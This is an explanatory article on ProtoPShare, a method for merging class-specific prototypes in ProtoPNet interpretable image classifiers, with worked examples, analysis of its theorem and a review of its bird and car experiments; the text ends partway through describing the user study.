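# Bartosz Zieliński and ProtoPShare: sharing prototypes between classes in interpretable image classifiers

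## Zieliński's approach and the network that ProtoPShare starts from

ProtoPShare is a method for building image classifiers that justify a prediction by pointing to similar parts of training images. Such a classifier might call a bird a red-bellied woodpecker because its head looks like that of one woodpecker in the training set and its wing looks like that of another. The method starts from an older network, ProtoPNet, in which every stored part belongs to exactly one class, and changes it so that several classes can share a part. Dawid Rymarczyk, Łukasz Struski, Jacek Tabor and Bartosz Zieliński, all at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, introduced the method in *ProtoPShare* (2020) and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. The paper appeared in 2021 at KDD, a data mining conference.

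Zieliński, the senior author, came to interpretable image classifiers from medical image analysis. In a March 2023 talk, *Interpretable Deep Learning with Prototypical Part*, he listed a 2007 master's thesis on detecting narrowed finger joints in hand X-rays and a 2012 doctorate on detecting rheumatoid lesions in the same kind of image. His Jagiellonian University staff page, *dr hab. Bartosz Zieliński, prof. UJ*, lists later work on bacterial colonies, microscope images of fungi and the diagnosis of lung cancer. By May 2026 he was also director of the university's AI centre, according to the Jagiellonian Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *News*.

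The talk's case for models that explain themselves was that people use deep learning widely because it performs so well, but a standard deep network is a black box, and "wrong decisions can be costly and dangerous". NCN's *Interpretable and sustainable artificial intelligence with intuitive explanations*, the summary of a grant Zieliński leads from Poland's National Science Centre, adds that users such as physicians need to see a model's decisions in a form they can trust. That trust is justified only if the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, which depends on where the explanation comes from.

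### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

One option is to train a network first and analyse it afterwards, which researchers call post hoc explanation. Its best-known product is the saliency map, which marks how much each pixel mattered for the classification. Post hoc methods are convenient because they don't require changing the network's architecture. But Rymarczyk and colleagues point out that the explanations can be fragile, and that they can be unfaithful, meaning they don't match the computation behind the prediction.

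The alternative is to design the network so that every prediction has to pass through something a person can inspect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) did this in *This Looks Like That* with ProtoPNet (Prototypical Part Network). ProtoPNet scores how similar parts of a photograph are to stored parts of training images. Its prediction is only a weighted sum of those scores, so a person who reads the scores and weights can see how the network reached its decision. Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet with attention-based networks, which highlight parts of an image but don't show earlier examples that those parts resemble.

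However, this faithfulness covers only the arithmetic from the similarity scores onwards. The layers that determine what counts as similar are ordinary convolutional layers, as opaque as those of any other network. A high score between two heads therefore does not show whether they matched because of shape, colour or something else.

### One photograph through ProtoPNet

Chen and colleagues use a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker as an example. It enters the network as a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. The backbone, a stack of convolutional layers from a standard network such as VGG-19 or ResNet-34, processes it first. Its weights are already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs. Two small extra layers then produce a 7 × 7 grid with one feature vector in each cell. Each of these 49 vectors, called a patch, represents one region of the image.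 In the ProtoPShare experiments, a patch consists of 256 numbers.

The network also holds a list of prototypes. A prototype is a vector of the same length as a patch, and it stands for a part of a training image, such as a woodpecker's head. ProtoPNet measures the Euclidean distance d between each prototype and each of the 49 patches, and converts it into a similarity score:

log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

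Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score falls as the distance grows, but not evenly. With ε = 0.0001, for instance, the formula gives these values:

| Squared distance d² | Similarity score |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0 | 9.21 |

The score therefore barely changes among patches far from the prototype and rises steeply as a patch gets close to matching it exactly, so one near match counts for much more than several weak ones.

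For each prototype, the network uses only the highest of the 49 scores as the prototype's activation, so a woodpecker's head counts the same wherever it appears in the picture. The 49 scores also form a small map, which is enlarged to the size of the photograph for the explanation, giving a heat map of where the prototype matched.

In the woodpecker photograph, a head prototype of the correct class has an activation of 6.499 and a wing prototype has one of 4.392. For each class, the last layer multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the products to get the class's logit. If both weights were 1, the head and the wing would together add 10.891 to the logit of the red-bellied woodpecker, and the other prototypes of the class would add their own contributions. The network computes logits for the other 199 species in the same way, and the softmax function then turns all 200 logits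 into probabilities.

Similar species can receive close scores, since the prototypes of one also match parts of images of the other. In another of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow activates a head prototype of its own species at 3.954 and a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow at 1.447.

### How the network learns its prototypes

The training images have species labels but no labels for heads, wings or feet. People apply words like "head" to the prototypes after training. Training has three stages, and Chen and colleagues allow them to be repeated.

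The first stage adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together by gradient descent, while the last layer stays fixed. Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, so a resemblance to a cardinal's head counts in favour of the cardinal and against the other 199 species. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, has three terms:

cross-entropy + λ₁ × cluster + λ₂ × separation

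Cross-entropy penalises wrong predictions. The cluster term is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the image's class, averaged over all training images. It is low when every image has at least one patch close to at least one prototype of the right class. An image does not have to match all ten prototypes of its class, because it may not show every part of the object. A photograph of a bird from behind, for example, does not show the belly.

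The separation term uses the same calculation with the prototypes of all the other classes, but with a minus sign in front. The loss therefore falls as the smallest distance between the image and any of those prototypes grows. Rymarczyk and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.8 and λ₂ to 0.08, so the pull towards prototypes of the right class has ten times the weight of the push away from the others.

The second stage is projection. After gradient descent, a prototype is only a vector with no corresponding picture. Projection replaces it with the nearest patch from the training images of its class. To display the prototype, the network computes its heat map on the image that supplied the patch and draws the smallest rectangle around the pixels in the top 5% of the map.

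Moving the prototypes like this could change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it does not. They assume, among other things, that the prototypes move only a short way relative to their distance from the image's patches, and that a prototype has zero weight for classes other than its own. Then the correct class's logit falls by at most m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no other logit rises by more than that. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. A correct prediction stays the same if the correct class's logit exceeds the next highest by at least twice this bound.

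The bound is loose because the product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always above 2. With ten prototypes per class, the bound therefore exceeds 10 × log 2, or about 6.9, however little the prototypes move, and the theorem covers only predictions with a lead of nearly 14 points or more. It gives a reason to expect small moves to be harmless but doesn't show that they are harmless for most photographs.

The third stage trains only the last layer's weights. It optimizes them for accuracy while penalizing those that connect a prototype to classes other than its own, which drives most of these weights from their initial value of −0.5 towards zero. This is partly to make predictions easier to interpret. With large negative weights, the model could assign a bird to one species mainly because the bird lacks the parts of another, and Chen and colleagues wanted predictions to be based on what the bird does resemble.

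### Two problems with one class per prototype

ProtoPNet gives each class ten prototypes of its own, which makes 2,000 for 200 bird species and 1,960 for 196 car models. Someone checking a single prediction can concentrate on the predicted species' ten prototypes, but understanding what the whole bird model has learned requires looking through all 2,000, many of which will be near-duplicates. Rymarczyk and colleagues give the example of Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow, which have separate prototypes for what is visibly the same kind of eye. They also argue that the large number in itself makes the model less interpretable, because an interpretable model should be small and simple.

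The other problem comes from the separation term. Suppose two species both have a bright belly and greyish wings, and each has a prototype for this. A photograph of the first species will then contain a patch close to the second species' prototype, which raises the loss. Training can lower it by encoding the two bellies differently, using whatever distinguishes the photographs. The two prototypes then look alike to a person but lie far apart in the network's feature space. Rymarczyk and colleagues found such pairs among the birds and the cars, including two car prototypes that both showed a fender. Paired prototypes often differed in their distribution of colours.

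This is a side effect of the separation term, which pushes the prototypes of a class toward capturing what is characteristic of that class and absent from others, as Chen and colleagues intended. It works well for a feature that only one species has. But closely related birds share most of their features, as do two versions of the same car, and a network trained this way has no way to record that these features are shared.

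Rymarczyk and colleagues add that the distance between look-alike prototypes can make predictions unstable. This is plausible, because if a small difference in colour decides which of two bellies a patch matches, a change in the lighting could change the match. But they infer this from the distances and do not test it separately from the other effects of merging.

### What ProtoPNet's own pruning deletes

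ProtoPNet already had a way to reduce the number of prototypes. Chen and colleagues noticed that the training patches nearest to a prototype mostly come from the prototype's own class and show the same body part. When the nearest patches come from several classes, the prototype usually represents background, such as leaves or sky, and the network can delete it automatically.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, ran this procedure on a ProtoPNet for the 200 bird species, with VGG-19 as the backbone. They looked at the six training patches nearest to each prototype and deleted the prototype if fewer than three came from its own class. This removed 666 prototypes. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%, then recovered to 78.0% after they optimised the last layer again.

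By that measure the deleted prototypes were almost dispensable. Rymarczyk and colleagues took a less favourable view of ProtoPNet's pruning because around 30% of the prototypes it removed represented meaningful parts of a bird or car rather than background. They wrote that the high number surprised them. The figure is rough because it rests on their own inspection, and they give examples from both datasets but no rule for what counted as meaningful. It also implies that most of the deletions were correct.

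The rule makes these mistakes because it uses only the class labels of the neighbouring patches. Leaves appear behind many species, so a leaf prototype has neighbours from many classes. A prototype of a striped wing shared by several sparrow species also has neighbours from several classes. The rule therefore does not distinguish a useless prototype from one that describes a feature common to several species.

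The recovery that Wang and colleagues measured does not settle the matter either. In a network with ten prototypes per class, the remaining prototypes can make up for a lost one in the logits. But once the striped-wing prototype is gone, the explanation can no longer include that feature, even when a birdwatcher would mention it first. Rymarczyk and colleagues objected to losing important prototypes merely because they resembled another class, and this led them to merge-pruning, in which a class that loses a prototype takes over a similar one from another class.

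## How ProtoPShare finds and merges similar prototypes

Merge-pruning starts from a trained ProtoPNet. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Rymarczyk (2023) describes ProtoPShare as combining prototypes that are already trained. To use the code that Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues released, the user crops and augments the bird photographs, trains a ProtoPNet with the code from Chen and colleagues, edits a settings file and then starts the pruning.

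### The procedure step by step

1. Train a ProtoPNet in the usual way.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of prototypes. For the 2,000 bird prototypes, this means 1,999,000 pairs.
3. Take the most similar pairs, enough of them to remove about ζ percent of the prototypes. In each pair, delete one prototype and add its last-layer weights to those of the other.
4. Fine-tune the network for 25 iterations.
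5. Return to step 2, and stop when the network is small enough.

Rymarczyk and colleagues tried values of 5, 10 and 15 for ζ. They write "about" ζ percent because several pairs can have the same similarity. Their definition does not specify whether the percentage refers to the original number of prototypes or to the number still left. With ζ at 5, going from 2,000 prototypes to 400 takes 16 steps if each step removes 5% of the original number, but 32 steps, with twice as much fine-tuning, if each removes 5% of those still left.

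In his 2023 talk, Zieliński gave a simpler version that repeatedly finds the two most similar prototypes and merges them into one. This is the same procedure with the smallest possible step, merging one pair at a time.

The procedure has no built-in stopping point. Rymarczyk and colleagues advise users to monitor accuracy on a validation set (labelled images kept out of training), because at some point another round of merging makes accuracy drop sharply. They also give no rule for which prototype of a pair to keep, and the similarity can't be used to choose because it is the same in both directions.

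In the version that worked best, fine-tuning changes only the last layer, so the backbone and prototypes that determine the activations stay the same. The similarity between two prototypes therefore never changes while both remain in the network, and the ranking of the pairs is fixed before the first merge. A smaller ζ mainly gives the last layer more chances to adapt between merges.

### Similarity measured by activations

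The obvious way to compare two prototypes is to measure the distance between their vectors. But because of the separation term, prototypes that look alike can lie far apart. Rymarczyk and colleagues therefore compare how the prototypes behave on the training images. They call two prototypes p and q similar if their activations are nearly the same on image after image:

similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σ (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

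Here g(x, p) is the activation of prototype p on image x, and the sum runs over all training images. Smaller differences give a smaller sum and a larger similarity. ProtoPShare calls this measure data-dependent similarity.

An invented example with three training images shows how it works:

| Prototype | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Similarity to p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | |
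| q | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 16.7 |
| r | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.07 |

The activations of p and q differ by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The squares of these differences add up to 0.06, so the similarity is 1/0.06, or about 16.7. The activations of p and r differ by 2.6, 2.4 and 1.0, whose squares add up to 13.52, so their similarity is about 0.07. ProtoPShare would merge p with q long before it merged p with r. The calculation does not directly use the positions of the three vectors in feature space.

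The idea has precedents in methods for shrinking neural networks. Some remove filters (the small pattern detectors in convolutional layers) based only on their weights, while others use the filters' responses to data. Rymarczyk and colleagues mention one that clusters these responses and replaces each cluster with an average. ProtoPShare instead keeps one of the original prototypes, so that its explanations can still show a patch of a real photograph, which an average of two patches would usually not correspond to.

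### How distant prototypes can have similar activations

Rymarczyk and colleagues see the main advantage of their measure as its ability to find similar prototypes even when they are far apart in feature space. Two distant prototypes can't both match the same patch closely, though, because if they are a distance D apart, every patch is at least D/2 away from one of them. For example, if the squared distance between the prototypes is 4, any patch has a squared distance of at least 1 from one of them, and its score for that prototype is at most 0.69.

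Two prototypes can still have similar activations if each closely matches a different patch of the same photograph. The network computes where each prototype matches, but the measure uses only the highest score. The two patches may well show the same thing, since a bird's belly can cover several of the 49 cells, but they may also show different parts of the bird. If every bird with a red crown in the training set also has a barred wing, a crown prototype and a wing prototype could have high activations on the same photographs and low ones on the rest, and they would count as similar. This is an inference from the formula, and it's unclear how often it happens in practice. The two activations would have to be about equally strong, and photographs that show only one of the parts would lower the similarity.

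Distant prototypes can also have similar activations because both activations are weak. Far from a prototype, the score barely changes with distance, so two prototypes that rarely have a close match will have similar scores on most images, even if they represent different things.

This makes one piece of evidence in the preprint harder to interpret. Rymarczyk and colleagues computed the distances between all pairs of bird prototypes, once from activations and once from the vectors themselves, and put both sets on a common scale. Only the histogram of activation-based distances has a peak at the low end, where the most similar pairs are. The team hypothesises that this peak consists of prototypes that mean the same thing but whose vectors are far apart, for example because their colours differ. That may be right for many of the pairs, but prototypes that seldom match anything closely could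 produce a peak in the same place.

### What happens to the weights

Suppose that p is an eye prototype of Henslow's sparrow and q an eye prototype of Lincoln's sparrow. In the last layer, p has a weight of 1.0 for Henslow's sparrow and 0 for Lincoln's, while q has 0 for Henslow's and 0.9 for Lincoln's. ProtoPShare deletes q and adds its weights to those of p:

(1.0, 0) + (0, 0.9) = (1.0, 0.9)

The remaining prototype now counts for both species. In the full bird network, each prototype has 200 weights, one per species, and the addition works the same way for all of them.

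With the activations from the table, the effect on the first image is small. Before the merge, the eye contributed 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52 to the logit of Lincoln's sparrow. Afterwards it contributes 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.70. The logit of Henslow's sparrow does not change, because its prototype was kept. If the deleted prototype had been r, with the same weights as q, the contribution to Lincoln's sparrow would have risen from 0.36 to 2.70.

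Deleting q and adding its weights to p's changes each class's logit by q's weight for that class times the difference between the activations of p and q. If the activations are equal, the logits don't change, which is why it makes sense to add the weights rather than average them. For each class, the sum of the squared changes over the training images is q's squared weight divided by the similarity of p and q. Merging the most similar pairs first therefore comes close to choosing the merges that change the logits least, but not exactly, because the similarity measure ignores the weights. A prototype with weights near zero could be removed with almost no effect on the logits, however unusual its activations.

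Comparing the logits of the two classes reveals a drawback of the merge. On the first image, the shared eye now adds 3.0 points to Henslow's sparrow and 2.7 to Lincoln's, so it hardly helps to tell the two apart, and the network has to rely on other prototypes. If two species came to share all their prototypes, the network could separate them only by the differences between their weights.

### Long chains of merges

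Rymarczyk and colleagues show a case in which ProtoPShare merged 18 prototypes from 17 classes into one. All 18 pictures show a belly brighter than the wings. At least one species must have contributed two of the prototypes, so if both had a weight of 1, the shared prototype would start with a weight of 2 for that species, until fine-tuning adjusted it.

In a group like this, one prototype may merge into a second, which later merges into a third, even though the first and third resemble each other less than either resembles the second. Small differences can add up this way. Fine-tuning can partly compensate by changing how much the surviving prototype counts for each class, but it can't restore the distinctions that the deleted prototypes made. The bellies suggest that a long series of merges can still produce a coherent group, though they are a single example chosen for the paper.

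Merging also changes which pictures the explanations show. In ProtoPNet, an explanation for Lincoln's sparrow shows parts of Lincoln's sparrows. After the merge in the example above, it would compare the bird's eye with that of a Henslow's sparrow. The shared belly prototype has a single picture from one species, and explanations for the other 16 species have to use it too.

This follows from the procedure and is not necessarily a fault. If the feature is common to both species, a picture of either one illustrates it, and the score still enters the prediction as the explanation shows. But a user who doesn't know about the sharing could take the picture for an example of the predicted species. The choice of picture is also somewhat arbitrary, because the paper gives no rule for which prototype to keep. In ProtoPool, a later method from the same group, projection can select a patch from any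 class that shares the prototype.

### A theorem about unchanged predictions

Rymarczyk and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a merge leaves a prediction unchanged. They model it on Chen and colleagues' theorem about projection, because replacing a class's prototype with another has much the same effect as moving the original.

The bound has the same form as before, but it counts only the n prototypes that a class loses in the merge. If the network classifies an image correctly and the assumptions hold, the correct class's logit falls, and any other logit rises, by at most

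n × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

with each class's own n. Here δ limits how far apart the merged prototypes may be. The prediction stays the same if the correct class leads by at least its own bound plus the largest bound among the other classes.

The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) lies between 2 and 2.25, so the theorem allows a change of 0.69 to 0.81 per merged prototype. If the correct class and the most affected other class lose one prototype each, a lead of about 1.4 to 1.6 points is enough, which is a fairly modest requirement for a single pruning step. But going from 2,000 prototypes to 400 removes eight per class on average, and the theorem would then require a lead of at least 11 points. The theorem also assumes that every prototype has a weight of 1 for the classes it belongs to and 0 for the rest, which may not hold after fine-tuning.

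The assumptions about distance are more of a problem. Rymarczyk and colleagues require the distance between the two merged prototypes to be only a fraction of the distance between the deleted prototype and its nearest patch. This fraction is at most about 0.41 for the correct class, and at most about 0.2 for the other classes whatever the value of δ. The theorem therefore covers only prototypes that lie close together, although the new similarity measure was meant for merging prototypes that are far apart.

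### Why projected prototypes cannot meet the condition

The preprint also defines the nearest patch incorrectly. In ProtoPNet's theorem, it is the patch nearest to the prototype in the image that the network is classifying. Rymarczyk and colleagues instead choose it from the patches of all training images. But projection has already replaced every prototype with a training patch, so the distance from a prototype to its nearest training patch is zero.

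With a distance of zero, the condition for the correct class says that the two merged prototypes must be zero apart. Only exact duplicates qualify. For all other classes, the condition becomes

distance between p and q ≤ θ × 0 − √ε

where θ is the fraction from above and ε is the positive constant from the similarity score. The right-hand side is negative, and a distance can't be. So the theorem stops applying as soon as any class other than the correct one loses a prototype, which will happen in practically every pruning step.

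The same definition causes a problem in the proof, where the formula for a class's logit uses the distance between each prototype and its nearest training patch. This distance does not depend on the image being classified, so the formula would give every image the same logits. The definition is most likely a slip. Taking the nearest patch from the image being classified, as Chen and colleagues did, makes the formula describe the network correctly, and the inequalities in the proof still hold.

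The repaired theorem still applies only to near-duplicate prototypes, which the ordinary distance between vectors would have found too. For the correct class, it also requires the deleted prototype to be within a distance of √(1 − δ) of the image's nearest patch. Together with the limit on the fraction, this means merged prototypes can be at most about 0.17 apart (a squared distance of 0.03). This limit tightens as the image matches the deleted prototype more closely. If the nearest patch is 0.1 away from the deleted prototype, the two prototypes can be at most about 0.04 apart.

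The version that Rymarczyk and colleagues published at KDD in August 2021 kept a theoretical analysis. Samek (2023), a TU Berlin professor who reviewed Rymarczyk's thesis, called the analysis interesting in *Report for the Dissertation “Interpretable Deep Learning with Prototypical Parts”* and said that it improves the theoretical understanding of how merging changes predictions. His report does not discuss the theorem's assumptions.

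A simpler guarantee, which the preprint doesn't mention, follows from the similarity measure and does cover distant prototypes. The squared differences between two prototypes' activations on the training images add up to 1 divided by their similarity, so the difference on any one image is at most the square root of that sum. For p and q in the example, with a similarity of 16.7, the limit is about 0.24. The weight is 0.9, so before fine-tuning the merge can change the logit of Lincoln's sparrow by at most 0.22 on any training image. The largest change in the example was 0.18. The guarantee doesn't cover new photographs, which might closely match one of the two prototypes but not the other.

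## What the bird and car experiments show

No guarantee covers new photographs, so only experiments can show how merging affects how they are classified. Rymarczyk and colleagues used bird photographs from the CUB-200-2011 dataset and car photographs from the Stanford Cars dataset. They cropped each photograph to the bird or car, using boxes that come with the datasets, and added rotated, skewed, sheared and flipped copies for training.

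All the accuracies below are for cropped images, which are easier to classify. Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with three different backbones on cropped and on full bird photographs, and each network's accuracy (the percentage of test photographs it classifies correctly) was 4 to 6 points lower with the full photographs.

The backbones were ResNet-34, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161, standard networks whose names give their number of layers. Rymarczyk and colleagues compared ProtoPShare with ordinary ProtoPNets and with networks in which all classes shared all the prototypes. Both kinds had ProtoPShare's final number of prototypes from the start of training.

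| Dataset | Backbone | Final prototypes | ProtoPShare | Small ProtoPNet | Shared from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | ResNet-34 | 400 | 74.7% | 72.6% | 68.3% |
| Birds | ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 73.6% | 71.5% | 69.4% |
| Birds | DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 74.7% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Birds | DenseNet-161 | 600 | 76.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| Cars | ResNet-34 | 480 | 86.4% | 84.7% | 65.4% |
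| Cars | DenseNet-121 | 980 | 84.8% | 78.4% | 63.6% |

### Is merging better than starting small?

ProtoPShare has the highest accuracy in every row. The small ProtoPNet is the more important comparison, because anyone who wants 400 bird prototypes could train a ProtoPNet with two per species. Merging prototypes instead raises accuracy by only about two points with the ResNet backbones. The gain is larger with the DenseNets, at about 6 points in two cases and 28.5 points for DenseNet-121 on birds.

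The 28.5-point difference seems more likely to come from a training run that went wrong than from having few prototypes. A full-size ProtoPNet with DenseNet-121 reaches about 80% on birds, and it's hard to see why cutting ten prototypes per species to five would lower that to 46.2% when the other backbones stay above 70% with as few or fewer. On cars, DenseNet-121 reaches 78.4% with five per class. Rymarczyk and colleagues point out that ProtoPShare doubles the accuracy of sharing from the start with DenseNet-121, but that comparison uses the same odd result.

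The bird and car results include one accuracy per network and no spread over repeated runs, so a failed run would be hard to spot. Chen and colleagues trained each of their bird networks three times and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 points. If ProtoPShare varies about as little, a lead of two points is more than noise. The small ProtoPNet for cars has 480 prototypes, which don't divide evenly among 196 car models, and the preprint doesn't explain how they were distributed.

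The baseline that shares prototypes from the start of training is a weak comparison for ProtoPShare. Rymarczyk and colleagues connected every prototype to every class and trained the network with cross-entropy alone, without ProtoPNet's cluster and separation terms, so the low accuracy could come from the sharing or from the simpler loss. They also note that this network doesn't explain its predictions clearly, because every prototype belongs to every class. This way of sharing works badly, but the experiment doesn't show that sharing requires a finished ProtoPNet. ProtoPool later learned during training which classes should share a prototype.

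### The cost compared with a full-size ProtoPNet

Rymarczyk and colleagues conclude that ProtoPShare reduces the number of prototypes "while maintaining high accuracy". However, they show their own networks' accuracy before merging only in plotted curves, so readers have to estimate how much accuracy a ProtoPNet would lose through merging.

Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, the paper that introduced ProtoPool, list full-size ProtoPNets next to ProtoPShare:

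| Dataset | Backbone | ProtoPNet prototypes | ProtoPNet | ProtoPShare | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | ResNet-34 | 1,655 | 79.5% | 74.7% | −4.8 |
| Birds | ResNet-152 | 1,734 | 78.6% | 73.6% | −5.0 |
| Birds | DenseNet-121 | 1,476 | 79.2% | 74.7% | −4.5 |
| Birds | DenseNet-161 | 1,527 | 79.9% | 76.5% | −3.4 |
| Cars | ResNet-34 | 1,960 | 86.1% | 86.4% | +0.3 |
| Cars | DenseNet-121 | 2,000 | 86.8% | 84.8% | −2.0 |

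The bird counts are below 2,000, presumably because ProtoPNet's own pruning had already removed some prototypes. The list appears to contain two errors. It gives the second car network 2,000 prototypes instead of 1,960, and it gives ProtoPShare 600 prototypes for DenseNet-121 on birds, where the original paper reports 1,000 with the same accuracy.

On cars with ResNet-34, ProtoPShare keeps a quarter of the prototypes and loses no accuracy. On birds, it loses 3.4 to 5 percentage points. With ResNet-34, the share of misidentified birds rises from 20.5% to 25.3%, an increase of almost a quarter. ProtoPShare is also 5.7 to 7.9 points less accurate on birds than the ordinary, non-interpretable networks that Chen and colleagues trained on the same backbones. That gap is too large to count as comparable accuracy by the standard of Chen and colleagues, who used the term for ProtoPNet when it trailed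 those networks by at most 3.5 points.

Some of the loss may not come from merging, because ProtoPShare did not necessarily start from the full-size networks in the table. If the networks it started from were weaker than usual, merging caused less of the loss than it appears from the table.

The reason merging harms bird classifiers more than car classifiers is also uncertain. The ProtoPool paper mentions that bird species resemble one another more than car models do. A bird classifier may therefore depend more on the small differences that merging removes.

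Rymarczyk and colleagues understate how much they reduced the number of prototypes. Their conclusion says "up to three times", but the number for birds fell fivefold, from 2,000 to 400, and the number for cars with ResNet-34 fell nearly fourfold. Samek wrote in his review of the thesis that the method performs well with a quarter of the prototypes, which is a fair description of the car result but omits the loss of accuracy on birds. With ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, the reported networks keep about half of their prototypes.

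The preprint doesn't explain how Rymarczyk and colleagues chose these final numbers. If they used accuracy on the test photographs to choose them, the reported accuracies would be slightly too high.

### Why random merging works so well

To test whether it matters which prototypes you merge, Rymarczyk and colleagues tried merging those with the closest vectors and, separately, merging prototypes at random. They also tested ProtoPNet's own pruning at several settings.

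ProtoPShare's activation-based similarity measure gave the highest accuracy at all pruning rates. Merging prototypes by distance did about as well at first but then lost accuracy faster. ProtoPNet's pruning fell between merging by distance and random merging in accuracy, and could remove at most about 30% of the prototypes. Random merging worked "surprisingly well", in the team's words, even with half the prototypes gone.

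A rough calculation suggests why. If random merging removes half of the 2,000 bird prototypes, each species keeps five of its own ten on average, and the chance that a species loses all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Fine-tuning can then shift weight from badly matched replacements to the species' remaining prototypes. With only 400 prototypes left, a species keeps two on average, and the chance of losing all ten rises to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. About 21 of the 200 species would then have only prototypes from other species.

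The network needs far fewer than ten prototypes per class for most of its accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a limited measure of how good the merges are. After a random merge, the explanation for one bird's tail might show another bird's beak, while the network still identifies the species correctly. Even random merging works well down to 1,000 prototypes, which is where the bird networks with ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 stop, so their accuracy is weak evidence that the merged prototypes mean the same thing. The ResNet-34 network is a harder test because it has only 400 prototypes.

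Rymarczyk and colleagues also took the five parts of each test photograph that had the highest prototype activations and checked how often the activated prototype belonged to the correct class. Only ProtoPShare's measure produced a steady rise in this proportion as pruning continued.

Part of such a rise is automatic. With 400 prototypes, each belongs to about five species on average, so a strongly activated prototype is more likely to belong to the right species by chance. But merging prototypes by distance or at random also spreads them over more classes, and neither method produced a steady rise. This is good evidence that the similarities ProtoPShare finds on the training photographs carry over to new ones, although two prototypes can be active on the same photographs without showing the same feature.

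### Small steps and a fixed backbone

Accuracy was higher when each pruning step merged 5% of the prototypes than when it merged 10% or 15%. Rymarczyk and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can repair a small change more easily than a large one. They expect that steps below 5% would improve accuracy further but require more computation, and they did not test them.

Smaller steps also mean more fine-tuning in total. If the percentages refer to the original number of prototypes, getting from 2,000 down to 400 takes 400 fine-tuning iterations with steps of 5% but only 150 with steps of 15%. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of gradual merging from the benefit of longer training. Giving the networks with larger steps more iterations would have controlled for training length.

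What fine-tuning was allowed to change made a bigger difference:

| Dataset | Backbone | All layers | Prototypes and last layer | Last layer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | ResNet-34 | 63.6% | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Birds | ResNet-152 | 68.2% | 71.6% | 73.6% |
| Birds | DenseNet-121 | 66.1% | 68.4% | 74.7% |
| Birds | DenseNet-161 | 65.3% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| Cars | ResNet-34 | 78.6% | 79.0% | 86.4% |
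| Cars | DenseNet-121 | 77.7% | 79.0% | 84.8% |

Fine-tuning only the last layer gives accuracy 5 to 11 points higher than fine-tuning all layers. ProtoPShare's advantage over a small ProtoPNet depends on this choice, because with all layers fine-tuned it was less accurate in five of the six cases. The exception was the suspicious DenseNet-121 result on birds.

Rymarczyk and colleagues don't offer a reason. The 25 iterations may be enough to disturb the match between patches and prototypes but too few to build a new one. Training only the last layer is much easier because the problem is convex, as Chen and colleagues showed, and so has no suboptimal local minima. It also keeps the pictures in the explanations accurate, because the prototypes don't move away from their training patches.

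### Altered photographs

Rymarczyk and colleagues also tested whether a network with fewer prototypes performs worse on altered photographs. They changed the brightness, contrast, saturation, hue or perspective of the images by increasing amounts, and compared a ProtoPShare network with 600 prototypes to a ProtoPNet pruned to 1,400 by its own method (the text also gives 1,600). Both networks used DenseNet-161.

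ProtoPShare did slightly better than ProtoPNet under the stronger changes. The abstract therefore claims that ProtoPShare is more robust, but the discussion of the experiment concludes only that having fewer prototypes does not make the network more susceptible. The more cautious conclusion is the better one, because the test covers a single backbone and the plot shows the difference between the two networks' accuracies rather than how much accuracy each one loses compared with unaltered photographs.

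The test also provides little evidence on whether ProtoPNet is unstable because it separates look-alike prototypes by colour. If that were the reason, ProtoPShare's advantage should be larger for changes in colour than for changes in perspective. Rymarczyk and colleagues report an advantage for all five kinds of change but do not examine whether its size differs between them.

### Which classes share prototypes

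Shared prototypes also show which classes the network treats as similar. Rymarczyk and colleagues draw a graph in which each class is a node and the strength of the link between two classes is the number of prototypes they share. The Audi S5 Coupe shares four prototypes with the Audi S5 Convertible and none with the Acura RL Sedan. Among the birds, Lincoln's sparrow shares three with the Savannah sparrow and none with the prairie warbler.

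The ProtoPShare paper suggests using the graph to group classes or to build a tool that shows the shared prototypes when a user selects a link. In his 2023 talk, Zieliński listed finding similarities between classes as a benefit of the group's methods.

The examples are sensible, but Rymarczyk and colleagues did not compare the bird graph with a biological classification or ask birdwatchers to judge it, so it's unclear how many of the links are meaningful.

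The graph also depends on when the merging stops. It has no links before the first merge, and later a single prototype can create many. The bright-belly prototype is shared by 17 species and links every pair of them, which makes 136 links. Most people would agree that these birds have bright bellies, but this is a much weaker resemblance than the one between two versions of an Audi S5. Counting shared prototypes helps to tell such cases apart, but the count leaves out the last-layer weights, and a prototype may matter a great deal for one species and hardly at all for another that shares it.

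### The user study

Rymarczyk and colleagues asked 57 participants to compare prototype pairs, because accuracy can't show whether merged prototypes look alike to people. Each question showed two sets of bird photographs in random order, with yellow boxes around the relevant parts. One set came from the pair of prototypes that ProtoPShare's measure ranked as most similar, and the other from the pair whose vectors were closest. Participants chose the set with the more consistent meaning, such as a white head or a striped wing, or answered that it was impossible to decide.

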